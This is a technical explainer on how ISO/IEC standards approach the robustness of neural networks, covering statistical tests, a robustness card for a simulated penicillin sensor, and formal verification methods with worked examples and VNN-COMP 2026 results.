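If the carmaker proves that the label stays the same up to 5 degrees, the proof, unlike a measurement, covers every angle in that range, including those nobody photographed. It gives no information about whether the network is right at 6 degrees.

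Statistical and empirical methods both depend on observation, and ISO/IEC separates them by reproducibility. In a statistical test, two laboratories that run the same network on the same 2,000 photographs with the same metric should get the same score, such as 93%. In an empirical test, two expert drivers may take the same car over the same mountain road and disagree about whether it behaved satisfactorily, because their assessment is partly subjective. Assessors can analyse the drivers' ratings statistically, but another pair of drivers might rate the car differently.

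The EU road test falls between the statistical and empirical categories. It resembles what ISO/IEC calls a field trial, an empirical method in which people try a new system in the situations it is intended for. Yet its result is a percentage of distance with a fixed pass mark, which leaves little room for opinion. A second drive would still involve different traffic, light and roadworks, and could give a different percentage. ISO/IEC says that statistical and empirical methods usually need to be used together. For a sign reader, this is because the photographs allow an exact comparison between networks, and the drive adds situations that nobody thought to photograph.

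## Statistical methods: measuring how performance changes

Statistical tests are reproducible, so a developer can use them to compare versions of a network or check a supplier's figures. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) lists four components of such a test: suitable test data, a setting of the model, a metric, and a method for deciding whether the result is good enough.

The test data has to cover the conditions that matter for the application. An assessor can record it, simulate it or take it from a similar application. ISO/IEC knows of no general method for determining whether a dataset is relevant, and notes that this often depends on human judgement.

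The setting of the model includes its numerical precision. Developers often store a network's weights with less precision so that it runs on a cheaper chip. The unit from the first section has weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and turns inputs of 2 and 1 into 0.7. If the chip stores weights only in steps of 0.25, −0.3 becomes −0.25 and the output becomes 0.75. One such change is harmless, but a large network has billions of weights, so a result for the original network may not hold for the copy in the car. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC recommends checking that the copy still meets the thresholds.

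### Metrics for numbers and labels

For networks that output a number, such as a temperature forecast, a common metric is the root mean square error (RMSE). With n forecasts, where ŷᵢ is a forecast and yᵢ the actual value:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

If four forecasts are off by 1, −1, 1 and 5 degrees, the squared errors add up to 28, their mean is 7, and the RMSE is about 2.6 degrees. This is higher than the average error size of 2 degrees because squaring gives the large error extra weight. A rise in RMSE counts as a drop in performance.

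The CEN-CENELEC edition of Part 1 describes the RMSE as the standard deviation of the errors, which is correct only if the errors average zero. If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, its errors have a standard deviation of zero but an RMSE of 2 degrees. The difference matters for robustness because an ageing sensor can produce a constant error like this.

For classifiers with two classes, the metrics come from four counts. Take the factory camera that inspects units for defects. A true positive (TP) is a defect it catches, and a false negative (FN) is a defect it misses. A false positive (FP) is a good unit it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a good unit it lets through. Then:

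accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged units that are defective, and recall is the share of defective units that the camera flags. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The table shows invented results for 2,000 units, 40 of them defective, which the camera inspects first in normal light and then in dim light.

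| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught (TP) | 30 | 12 |
| Defects missed (FN) | 10 | 28 |
| Good units flagged (FP) | 20 | 2 |
| Good units let through (TN) | 1,940 | 1,958 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Recall | 75.0% | 30.0% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

In dim light, the camera's recall falls by 45 points, which a manufacturer of brake parts would care about most. Yet its accuracy does not fall, and its precision improves because it now flags only the most obvious defects. One remedy in Part 1 is balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, which here falls from 87.0% to 64.9%.

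A camera like this usually computes a score for each unit and flags the unit if the score exceeds a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also flags more good units. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with recall on the vertical axis and the share of good units flagged on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, which also has a simple meaning:

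AUC = probability that a random defective unit scores higher than a random good unit

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has about 0.5. Suppose two defective units score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good units score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The defective unit scores higher in five of the six pairs of one defective and one good unit, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC can completely hide a loss of robustness. If dim light halves every score, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. But if the decision threshold is fixed at 0.5, the camera now flags nothing, and it misses the unit it previously caught because that unit's score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45. An assessor who reports AUC should therefore also report recall at the threshold the factory uses.

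### Common data, minimal pairs and paired sets

Part 1 calls the comparison of performance in normal and changed circumstances a contrastive measure. The comparison is informative only if the circumstance of interest causes the difference in performance, and whether it does depends on how the assessor obtained the data.

In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds of dataset. A common dataset is a single collection of examples that represents a domain, usually the one in which the system will be used. The assessor typically alters the examples automatically, for instance by blurring photographs. According to the contents list of Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), an annex covers alterations such as brightening, rotation and atmospheric turbulence for images, and ultrasound attacks for sound.

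A dataset of minimal pairs contains two versions of each example, which should differ only in the condition being tested. A carmaker could photograph each road sign from the same spot, once in dry weather and once in rain. If the network reads a sign correctly in the dry-weather photograph but misreads it in the other, rain is the obvious explanation.

Paired sets are two separate collections, one for normal and one for abnormal conditions, which can differ in size and come from different sources. They are usually easier to find. However, if the dry photographs come from Spain and most of the rainy ones from Norway, the drop in performance combines the effects of rain and Norwegian signs. The draft requires the tested circumstance to be the main difference between the two sets, but the scores alone cannot show whether it is.

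Minimal pairs avoid that problem, but they often have to be artificial. Software that draws streaks of rain over a dry photograph may leave out the reflections on the road and the raindrops on the lens, so a network could pass the artificial test and fail in real rain. If both kinds of data are available, it helps to use both, because a large decline in performance on the paired sets and none on the minimal pairs would show that something other than the simulated rain is responsible.

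ISO/IEC also includes cross-validation among the ways of preparing data. The developer usually splits a dataset into, say, five parts, trains a network on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If the five scores vary widely, the network depends heavily on which examples it trained on. Cross-validation assesses the training procedure more than the finished network, because each round produces a new network. All five parts also come from the same collection, so if it contains no rain, none of the scores measures performance in rain. The draft describes cross-validation as only a rough estimate of whether performance will hold, suitable for comparing algorithms.

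### Performance drop and the decision rule

The Part 3 draft has five approaches to measurement. ISO/IEC provides a pass rule for three of them and recommends using the other two, separability metrics and curvature analysis, only to compare models.

| Approach | What the assessor needs | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Labelled data from expected and changed conditions | Difference in a metric | Pass if below a threshold |
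| Targeted tests | Inputs, a known perturbation and an expected response | Share of tests failed | Pass if below a threshold |
| Separability metrics | The network and sample inputs | Estimate of the smallest change that alters the label | Comparing models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The network, inputs and a way to generate perturbations | Probability of a violation | Pass if below a threshold |
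| Curvature analysis | Training data and the network's outputs | Curvature of the outputs | Comparing models |

The most direct approach is to measure the drop in performance. Suppose a network labels 1,880 of 2,000 ordinary images correctly (94.0%) and 1,790 of 2,000 altered images (89.5%), a drop of 4.5 points. If the developer set a threshold of 5 points beforehand, the system "shall be considered robust" under the draft's rule because the drop is below the threshold.

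But another 4,000 images would have given a slightly different drop. If the two sets are independent random samples, the uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.940 × 0.060 / 2,000 + 0.895 × 0.105 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0087, or 0.87 points

95% interval = 4.5 ± 1.96 × 0.87 ≈ 2.8 to 6.2 points

If the assessor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop. This interval extends well above 5, so the true drop may be too large even though the network passes.

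Minimal pairs give a more precise estimate. Suppose the altered images are versions of the same 2,000 ordinary images, and the network goes from right to wrong on 100 pairs and from wrong to right on 10. The drop is still 90 images, or 4.5 points, but the interval narrows to about 3.5 to 5.5 points, which still includes the threshold.

The interval can also be much wider than the formula gives. If the 2,000 photographs in each set are 20 near-identical shots of each of 100 signs, the network will tend to get all 20 shots of a sign right or all 20 wrong. If this always happens, the test has only 100 independent results per set, and the interval runs from about −3 to 12 points.

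In Part 1, ISO/IEC instead has the assessor perform "an appropriate statistical test" to decide whether the model is sufficiently robust. It doesn't specify the test, and the choice can reverse the result. A strict assessor would assume that the true drop is at least 5 points and require strong evidence against this. With the two independent sets, a network whose true drop was exactly 5 points would show a drop of 4.5 or less about 28% of the time, far above the usual limit of 5%, so the tested network fails. A lenient assessor would assume that the drop is acceptable and require strong evidence that it isn't. That evidence is also lacking, so the same network passes.

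The strict test seems right for a safety-related system, because the developer should have to show that the system is robust. The test also requires a lot of data. If the measured drop stayed at 4.5 points, the developer would need about 16,300 images of each kind to pass.

Under the draft's rule, a developer with a poor network has a better chance of passing with a smaller test. The strict test avoids this problem. A network with a true drop of 6 points ought to fail, but with 2,000 images in each set, it has about a 13% chance of showing a drop below 5 points and passing. With 200 images in each set, the chance rises to about 36%. The draft does require datasets that represent the intended use, but its pass rule compares only the measured drop with the threshold, regardless of the number of images. The simplest repair would be to compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold.

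### Targeted tests

The draft's second approach requires the assessor to understand a perturbation well enough to produce it on demand. The assessor applies it to each input and checks whether the system responds correctly, instead of comparing scores. The result is the percentage of tests that fail, and the developer again sets the threshold in advance.

ISO/IEC illustrates this with CheckList, a method for testing language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. To test stability (whether the output stays the same), a program swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to a social media post. To test sensitivity (how much the output varies), it adds a positive phrase to a review and checks that the software's confidence in a positive verdict does not fall by more than a set amount. If 35 of 500 reviews get a different verdict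 after the letter swaps, the failure rate is 7%.

These tests often need no labels because they compare two outputs with each other, so a developer can run them on thousands of texts that nobody has read. But they measure consistency and can miss errors. For example, a program that calls every review positive has a failure rate of zero on the spelling test, even though it gets every negative review wrong.

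The expected response can also be wrong. Swapping two letters turns "a sacred place" into "a scared place", and a program that then changes its verdict may be responding correctly to the new meaning. A similar problem arises in a guide to the AI Act from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI. The guide gives the example of testing a system that identifies false complaints. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints and creates new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words. In a 200-word complaint, that means changing ten words, and changing a word such as "not" could reverse the meaning. Someone would have to read at least a sample of the altered complaints to find out how many still mean the same thing.

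### Approaches that search for weak points

The assessor uses the remaining three approaches to estimate how close the network is to failing, without having to specify a particular perturbation in advance.

Separability metrics estimate how large a change to the input must be before the label changes. One method in the draft does this through the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change near a given input. Suppose a network gives "car" a probability of 0.92 and "airplane" 0.08, so the gap is 0.84. If the gap can shrink by at most 4.2 for each unit of change to the image, the label is safe for any change smaller than:

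gap / L = 0.84 / 4.2 = 0.2 units

L is hard to calculate for a large network, so the method estimates it with extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The estimate can miss a steep spot and come out too low. If the true L is 8.4, the label is safe only up to 0.1 units, half the 0.2 that the method gave. This is a good reason for ISO/IEC to recommend such metrics only for comparing models, although the errors in the estimates can also differ between models.

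Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes a failure. This is difficult when failures are rare. If camera noise makes a network misread a sign once in a million times, a thousand random trials will almost certainly show no failure. The draft cites Stefan Webb and colleagues (2019), who use multi-level splitting to break one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones.

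For the sign, the assessor could track the margin, meaning the probability the network gives to the correct label minus the highest probability it gives to any other. The assessor generates 1,000 noisy images, keeps the tenth with the smallest margins, and generates 1,000 new images by varying the ones they kept, accepting only those with margins at least as small. They then repeat this until the worst tenth have negative margins, which means that the network misreads them. If this takes six rounds, the estimate is:

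P(failure) ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The assessor has found a one-in-a-million failure using thousands of images instead of millions, and can show the developer examples. In another version, by Karim Tit and colleagues (2021), the assessor uses a hypothesis test, accepting the network as locally robust if the estimated probability of failure is below a critical level.

ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods are not sound, meaning that a network may still have failures even if they detect none. The search works best when the margin shrinks gradually on the way to a failure. It may never find a noise pattern that causes a misreading if all similar patterns are harmless. The probability also depends on the kind of noise the assessor generates, and real cameras may produce a different kind.

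The draft also includes measures of the network's own uncertainty under this approach, such as Shannon entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p_k is:

H = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k

Entropy is 1 bit if the network gives "car" and "airplane" probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.4 bits if it gives them 0.92 and 0.08. ISO/IEC suggests that lower entropy across all predictions indicates greater robustness, but the evidence does not clearly support this. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which networks with more uncertain predictions were more robust to deliberate attacks. Entropy can also be low when the network is wrong. If the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99 when the picture shows a car, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

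Curvature analysis assumes that realistic inputs form a fairly simple surface, or manifold, within the huge space of possible inputs. For example, as a camera moves slowly around a parked car, its photographs trace a smooth path through that space, and the network's outputs trace another. The assessor measures how sharply the outputs bend. According to the draft, a simpler, less curved output surface means a more robust network.

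Low curvature doesn't prove low sensitivity. A function such as f(x) = 1,000x has no curvature, yet a tiny change in x causes a large change in the output. ISO/IEC recommends curvature, too, only for comparing models, and curvature seems the weakest of the five approaches as evidence about any particular system.

### Adversarial misclassification rates

Testing with random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. For deliberate attacks, ISO/IEC suggests a separate measure: the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker may alter each one up to a fixed limit. For images, the limit might be 2 brightness levels out of 256 per pixel.

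The draft names two ways to construct the altered inputs. In the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the tester calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes each pixel in whichever direction increases the error, by the full amount allowed. In Projected Gradient Descent, the tester takes many smaller steps, recalculates the directions after each one, and moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

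The misclassification rate depends on the attack as well as the network. Suppose the one-step method fools a network on 400 of 2,000 images and the many-step method fools it on 900. The rate is 20% by the first test and 45% by the second, and a better attack might raise it further. This is why Wang and colleagues describe adversarial testing as a way to find an upper bound on robustness. A low rate may mean only that the tester used a weak attack. The draft has no pass rule for this measure, and a developer who sets a threshold would also need to specify the attack.

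### A robustness card for a penicillin sensor

Engineers in industry complain that the standards do not specify which tests to run. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) propose a short standard form for networks that process time series, such as readings from factory sensors. They consider Part 1 too general for this purpose and argue that the formal methods of Part 2 do not suit most industrial networks.

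The example is a soft sensor, a program that estimates a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure directly. This one forecasts the concentration of penicillin, in grams per litre, in a simulated industrial fermentation tank. The network takes a window of 90 time steps of data and forecasts the next 30. Laboratory tests of real samples take time and vary, so a reliable forecast would save money.

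Windmann and colleagues first describe the conditions in which the network should work well. They then list stress scenarios, taking them from real batches or machines where possible and simulating the rest. The penicillin scenarios include sensor noise, missing data channels and injected faults. The tester computes every metric for each scenario and compares it with the result on ordinary test data. This is the same measure as the draft's performance drop, with a different name. For simulated faults, the tester also varies the severity. In an invented example, noise of 1%, 2% and 3% raises the RMSE from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0 grams per litre. The network copes until the noise exceeds 2% and then fails abruptly, which a test at 2% alone would miss.

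The form builds on *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann and Boschmann, 2025), which simulates sensor drift, noise and irregular sampling and combines the results into a single score for comparing forecasting networks. The card can include such a score, but it also identifies the worst scenario, which is more useful to someone deciding what to repair.

In their protocol, Windmann and colleagues allow a developer to define the intended conditions either by setting a range for each sensor or by estimating the outer edges of the training data. The second option could weaken the test. They also recommend looking for intended conditions that the training data lacks, and a developer who takes the second option will find hardly any, because the intended conditions were defined from that same data.

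The case study shows that a company can carry out such an assessment, and according to Windmann and colleagues most of the work is organising the data and scenarios. It is weaker evidence about the sensor itself, because the fermentation is synthetic, nobody has used the network to control a plant, and the completed card lists rare mechanical faults and long periods of fouling among the conditions it omits. Windmann and colleagues chart the scores for versions of the network across scenarios, but do not discuss in the text how far the forecasts deteriorated or what limit on deterioration would be acceptable. The Part 3 draft would require a developer to set and justify that limit before the test.

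### What a sample shows about untested inputs

The usual objection to all these methods is that a network can pass every test and still fail on the next input. AESIA raises this objection to tests on altered versions of particular examples, because their guarantees do not extend to other examples. It recommends making such tests as extensive as possible.

A random sample supports a limited claim about untested inputs, though the objection is right that it can't give certainty. Suppose a network reads 2,000 randomly chosen signs without an error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^2,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.15%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the network misreads at most 15 signs in 10,000. That may be enough if the network only warns the driver, but if it controls the brakes, the developer would probably need a far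 larger sample or another kind of evidence.

This calculation assumes that future signs come from the same population as the 2,000 in the sample. If the carmaker photographed only German signs, another 20,000 German photographs would reduce the standard error but would not show how well the system reads Finnish signs. Similarly, testing a cleaning robot in thousands of rooms with every crumb under a table cannot reveal a failure that occurs only when crumbs are elsewhere. Developers can find such failures only by testing in conditions the sample left out.

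## Formal methods: proving properties of a network

An engineer who uses formal methods proves a statement about every input in a given set, rather than testing a sample. However, the engineer has to describe the set exactly, and the proof can take impractically long to compute for a large network.

### Three steps and three outcomes

The introduction to Part 2 describes a classical approach with three steps. The engineer builds a mathematical model that captures everything the system can do, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a method that checks the model against the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample (a case where the system breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive answer. Building the model is easier for a trained network than for most software, because the network is already a formula with known weights.

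The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network assigns class A if y is above 0 and class B otherwise. At the point (1, 0), y is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the class is A. Suppose the class must stay A when each input moves by up to 0.1. Then x₁ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1.

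The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, in which the engineer calculates the range of each part of the formula from the ranges of its inputs:

x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2

x₁ − x₂ is between 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2

y is between 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7

This range extends below 0, so the result is inconclusive. But y can only be −0.1 if x₁ + x₂ is 0.8 and x₁ − x₂ is 1.2 at the same time. That happens at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.2, which is outside the permitted inputs.

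An exact analysis avoids the problem. Both sums are always positive here, so the ReLUs change nothing and the formula simplifies:

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 = 2x₂ + 0.3

With x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, y is between 0.1 and 0.5. It stays above 0, which proves the requirement. If each input may move by 0.2, the simplified formula still applies, but y falls to −0.1 at x₂ = −0.2. The point (1, −0.2) is therefore a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that point. The answer changes when 2x₂ + 0.3 reaches 0, at x₂ = −0.15, so the network is stable for all movements smaller than 0.15.

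| Each input may move by | Interval arithmetic | Exact analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.5: proof | 0.2 to 0.4: proof |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.7: inconclusive | 0.1 to 0.5: proof |
| 0.2 | −0.5 to 1.1: inconclusive | −0.1 to 0.7: counterexample |

### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if it never proves something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound, because the true range of y always lies inside the calculated one, but the table shows that it is incomplete. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC likewise says that formal methods in general can be sound but may be incomplete.

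A sound method can still give wrong results if the software has a bug. This happens regularly at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which verification tools attempt the same set of problems. In the latest one, tools earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty. One tool received 955, partly because a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples.

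False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because running the network once can check a counterexample but not a proof. The competition therefore includes problems whose answers are known in advance, and networks in which the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

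Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each calculation, so the model being checked differs slightly from the system that runs. At the point (1, −0.15), y is 0 in exact arithmetic and the answer is B, but in standard double-precision arithmetic y is about 0.00000000000000006 and the answer is A. The competition's organisers settle such cases by running every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case could differ on another system.

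### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Part 2 defines four properties that an engineer might want to prove. Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. For a classifier F, an input x and a domain D of changed inputs, one can write it as:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in D

An engineer who wants to prove that a network keeps performing well on noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. ISO/IEC allows a closed question, such as whether the variation is under a threshold, and an open one, such as how large the stable domain is. For the small network, "Is the answer A whenever the inputs move by up to 0.1?" is a closed question, and the answer to the open question is 0.15.

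Like the CheckList tests, a stability proof can show that a network's answers are consistent without showing that they are right, so a cleaning robot that always heads for the table could still be stable. In the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC noted that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, and recommended it especially for decisions such as classification.

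The Part 3 draft treats stability as the whole AI system's ability to keep its output unchanged under specified perturbations. One of its suggestions is to add increasing amounts of random noise and check whether the output stays the same.

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. It suits networks that output a number, for which some variation is normal and the engineer only wants to limit it:

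|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in D

For the small network at (1, 0), y changes by at most ε = 0.2 when the inputs move by up to 0.1. For the penicillin sensor, an engineer might require that the forecast change by no more than 0.5 grams per litre when a temperature reading is off by up to 1 degree.

The ISO/IEC texts are inconsistent about whether sensitivity is desirable. By the definition in Part 2, a more sensitive network has a more variable output. But the published note to that definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". The 2022 draft had the opposite note, that sensitivity means responding to informative changes, so the published wording is probably an editing error. The Part 3 draft describes sensitivity partly as the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood", which makes it desirable. Anyone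 who reports a network's sensitivity should give the value of ε, because "high sensitivity" could mean either that the output varies a lot or that it stays within a neighborhood.

Relevance ranks the inputs by how much each affects the output. Near (1, 0), the small network's formula is 2x₂ + 0.3, so x₂ ranks first and x₁ has no effect. Near (0, 1), the formula is x₁ + x₂ + 0.3, so the two inputs matter equally. A ranking at one point can therefore be wrong at another. ISO/IEC warns about this in the Part 3 draft, and adds that people interpret the rankings subjectively, so they amplify their own bias when they generalise from a few of them. An engineer checking a sign reader would expect the digits' pixels to outrank the pole's, and would have to judge whether some influence from the pole is acceptable.

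Reachability concerns which states an agent can get into, for instance whether a cleaning robot can ever hit the wall. The Part 3 draft describes it as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the agent operates in a loop. Each action changes what the agent observes next, so the test inputs must form a coherent sequence. Sampling can miss the few sequences that lead to a collision. The draft recommends statistical methods only when the output space is small enough and the assessor tests enough sequences to cover the possibilities.

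### Local and global properties

A local property concerns the surroundings of one input, such as the point (1, 0) or a particular photograph. Local properties are easier to specify than global ones, and ISO/IEC says that engineers verify them more often. But each input needs its own proof, so an engineer with 2,000 photographs needs 2,000 proofs, plus another for each new photograph.

Many local proofs can be summarised by counting them. For one of the image classifiers at VNN-COMP 2026, researchers ran the winning tool on 10,000 test images. The network labelled 85.4% of them correctly. For 60.3%, the tool also proved that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a further 14.3%, the tool produced no result within 1,000 seconds, so the true share of stable, correct labels could be as high as 74.6%. The percentage comes from a sample,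 so it has the same limits as any other test score, even though each proof is certain.

A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easiest to state when each input has its own meaning. ISO/IEC gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance systems, where an engineer can specify valid ranges for the inputs. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and nobody can write down which combinations of brightness values make up a photograph of a road sign.

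Stability at every point is too much to ask of a classifier. As Wang and colleagues explain, Klas Leino and colleagues point out that some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change alters the label. For the small network, (1, −0.15) is such a point. Guy Katz and colleagues avoid this by comparing the numerical outputs for every pair of nearby inputs:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ ε for every x and x′ no more than δ apart

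The small network meets this condition with ε = 2δ, so moving each input by up to 0.1 from any starting point never changes y by more than 0.2. Leino and colleagues instead allow the classifier to give no classification near a decision boundary. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have no agreed definition of global robustness.

### Solvers

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. To check the small network, an engineer has the solver search for an x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and an x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1 for which y is 0 or less. Any solution is a counterexample to the requirement. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds.

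The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the case of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear formula, which a solver can handle quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. If the inputs of the small network could move by 0.6, either sum could be negative, and there would be four combinations. A solver can immediately discard the one in which both sums are negative, because they add up to 2x₁, which is at least 0.8. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and a solver has to discard nearly all of them without examining each one.

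Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logic about either-or choices with arithmetic. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks. They based it on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex works as follows:

1. It treats the input u and the output z of each ReLU as separate variables, and finds values that satisfy the linear constraints alone.
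2. Some pairs may then be impossible, such as u = −1 and z = 2. The algorithm corrects one value of the pair and readjusts the other variables.
3. If the same pair keeps going wrong, the algorithm splits the problem into the two cases of that ReLU and solves each separately.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks used to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

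Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is another exact approach. The engineer asks for the smallest possible y under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input u, somewhere between a negative number l and a positive number h, and output z. With a variable b that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ u

z ≤ h × b

z ≤ u − l × (1 − b)

The constraints force z to equal u if b is 1 and 0 if b is 0. When the inputs of the small network may move by 0.1, the smallest y is 0.1. This is above 0, so the requirement is proved.

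### Abstract interpretation

In abstract interpretation, a tool replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, and calculates how each layer of the network transforms that shape. Interval arithmetic is the simplest version, and its shapes are boxes. It was inconclusive for the small network because a box does not record that both sums depend on the same x₁ and x₂. A zonotope, a shape with pairs of parallel sides, does record this. The tool writes every quantity in terms of shared unknowns a and b, each between −1 and 1:

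x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.1b

x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.1a + 0.1b

x₁ − x₂ = 1 + 0.1a − 0.1b

y = 0.3 + 0.2b

The terms containing *a* cancel, and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.5, as before. Timon Gehr and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018 with a system called AI2, which can use boxes or zonotopes.

Zonotopes are less accurate when the sign of a ReLU's input is uncertain. If the input u can be anything from −1 to 3, no single straight line describes the ReLU, so the tool encloses it between straight lines. The upper line, z ≤ 0.75 × (u + 1), is exact at both ends but allows the output z to be as high as 0.75 at u = 0, where the true value is 0. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the result is inconclusive.

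The tool can then split the problem into smaller parts, a technique called branch and bound. Even interval arithmetic can prove that the small network tolerates movements of 0.1 if the engineer cuts the square of permitted inputs into 16 smaller squares. The lowest bound on y across them is 0.05. But cutting the range of every pixel in a 28 by 28 image into four would give 4⁷⁸⁴ pieces, so for large networks, tools tend to split on the sign of individual ReLUs' inputs. The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines this splitting with straight-line bounds and adjusts their slopes to tighten them.

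### Reachability analysis and model checking

With an agent, the engineer has to repeat the calculation for every step. Suppose a cleaning robot's network measures the distance d to the wall in centimetres and outputs a forward move of 0.5d − 10, where a negative number means backing up. The wheels may slip by up to 5 cm either way. The new distance is:

d_new = d − (0.5d − 10) ± 5 = 0.5d + 10 ± 5

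If the robot starts between 90 and 110 cm from the wall, it is between 50 and 70 cm away after one move, then between 30 and 50, then between 20 and 40. The engineer cannot continue this list forever, but can prove a minimum distance that holds after every move. If the distance is at least 10 cm, the next distance is at least 0.5 × 10 + 10 − 5 = 10 cm. Since the robot starts more than 10 cm away, it never gets closer than 10 cm, and a collision is unreachable. This holds only if the wheels never slip by more than 5 cm.

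Part 2 treats deterministic and non-deterministic environments separately. The slipping wheels make this environment non-deterministic, because the same move can have different results. One set of problems at VNN-COMP 2026 requires similar proofs for control systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 problems, but the networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

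Model checking is a method for systems with a finite number of states. Suppose the cleaning robot moves on a grid of 100 squares and its battery has 20 levels, giving 2,000 states. A model checker starts from the initial state and adds every state the robot could enter next, then every state after those, until it finds no new ones. If the robot can reach a state where its battery is empty and it is away from the charger, the checker outputs the sequence of moves that leads there. Oddly, the published Part 2 defines model checking as a "formal expression of a theory". In the 2022 draft, that was the definition of "model", and "model checking" only marked the field in which "model" has this meaning.

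The number of states grows very quickly. If each square may or may not contain a crumb, the number of states rises from 2,000 to 2,000 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³³. An engineer also has to divide continuous inputs, such as distances, into a finite number of ranges before a basic model checker can handle them.

### How large a network can engineers verify?

The competition had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 without a penalty, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The table shows the winner's results on six of the benchmarks.

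| Network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
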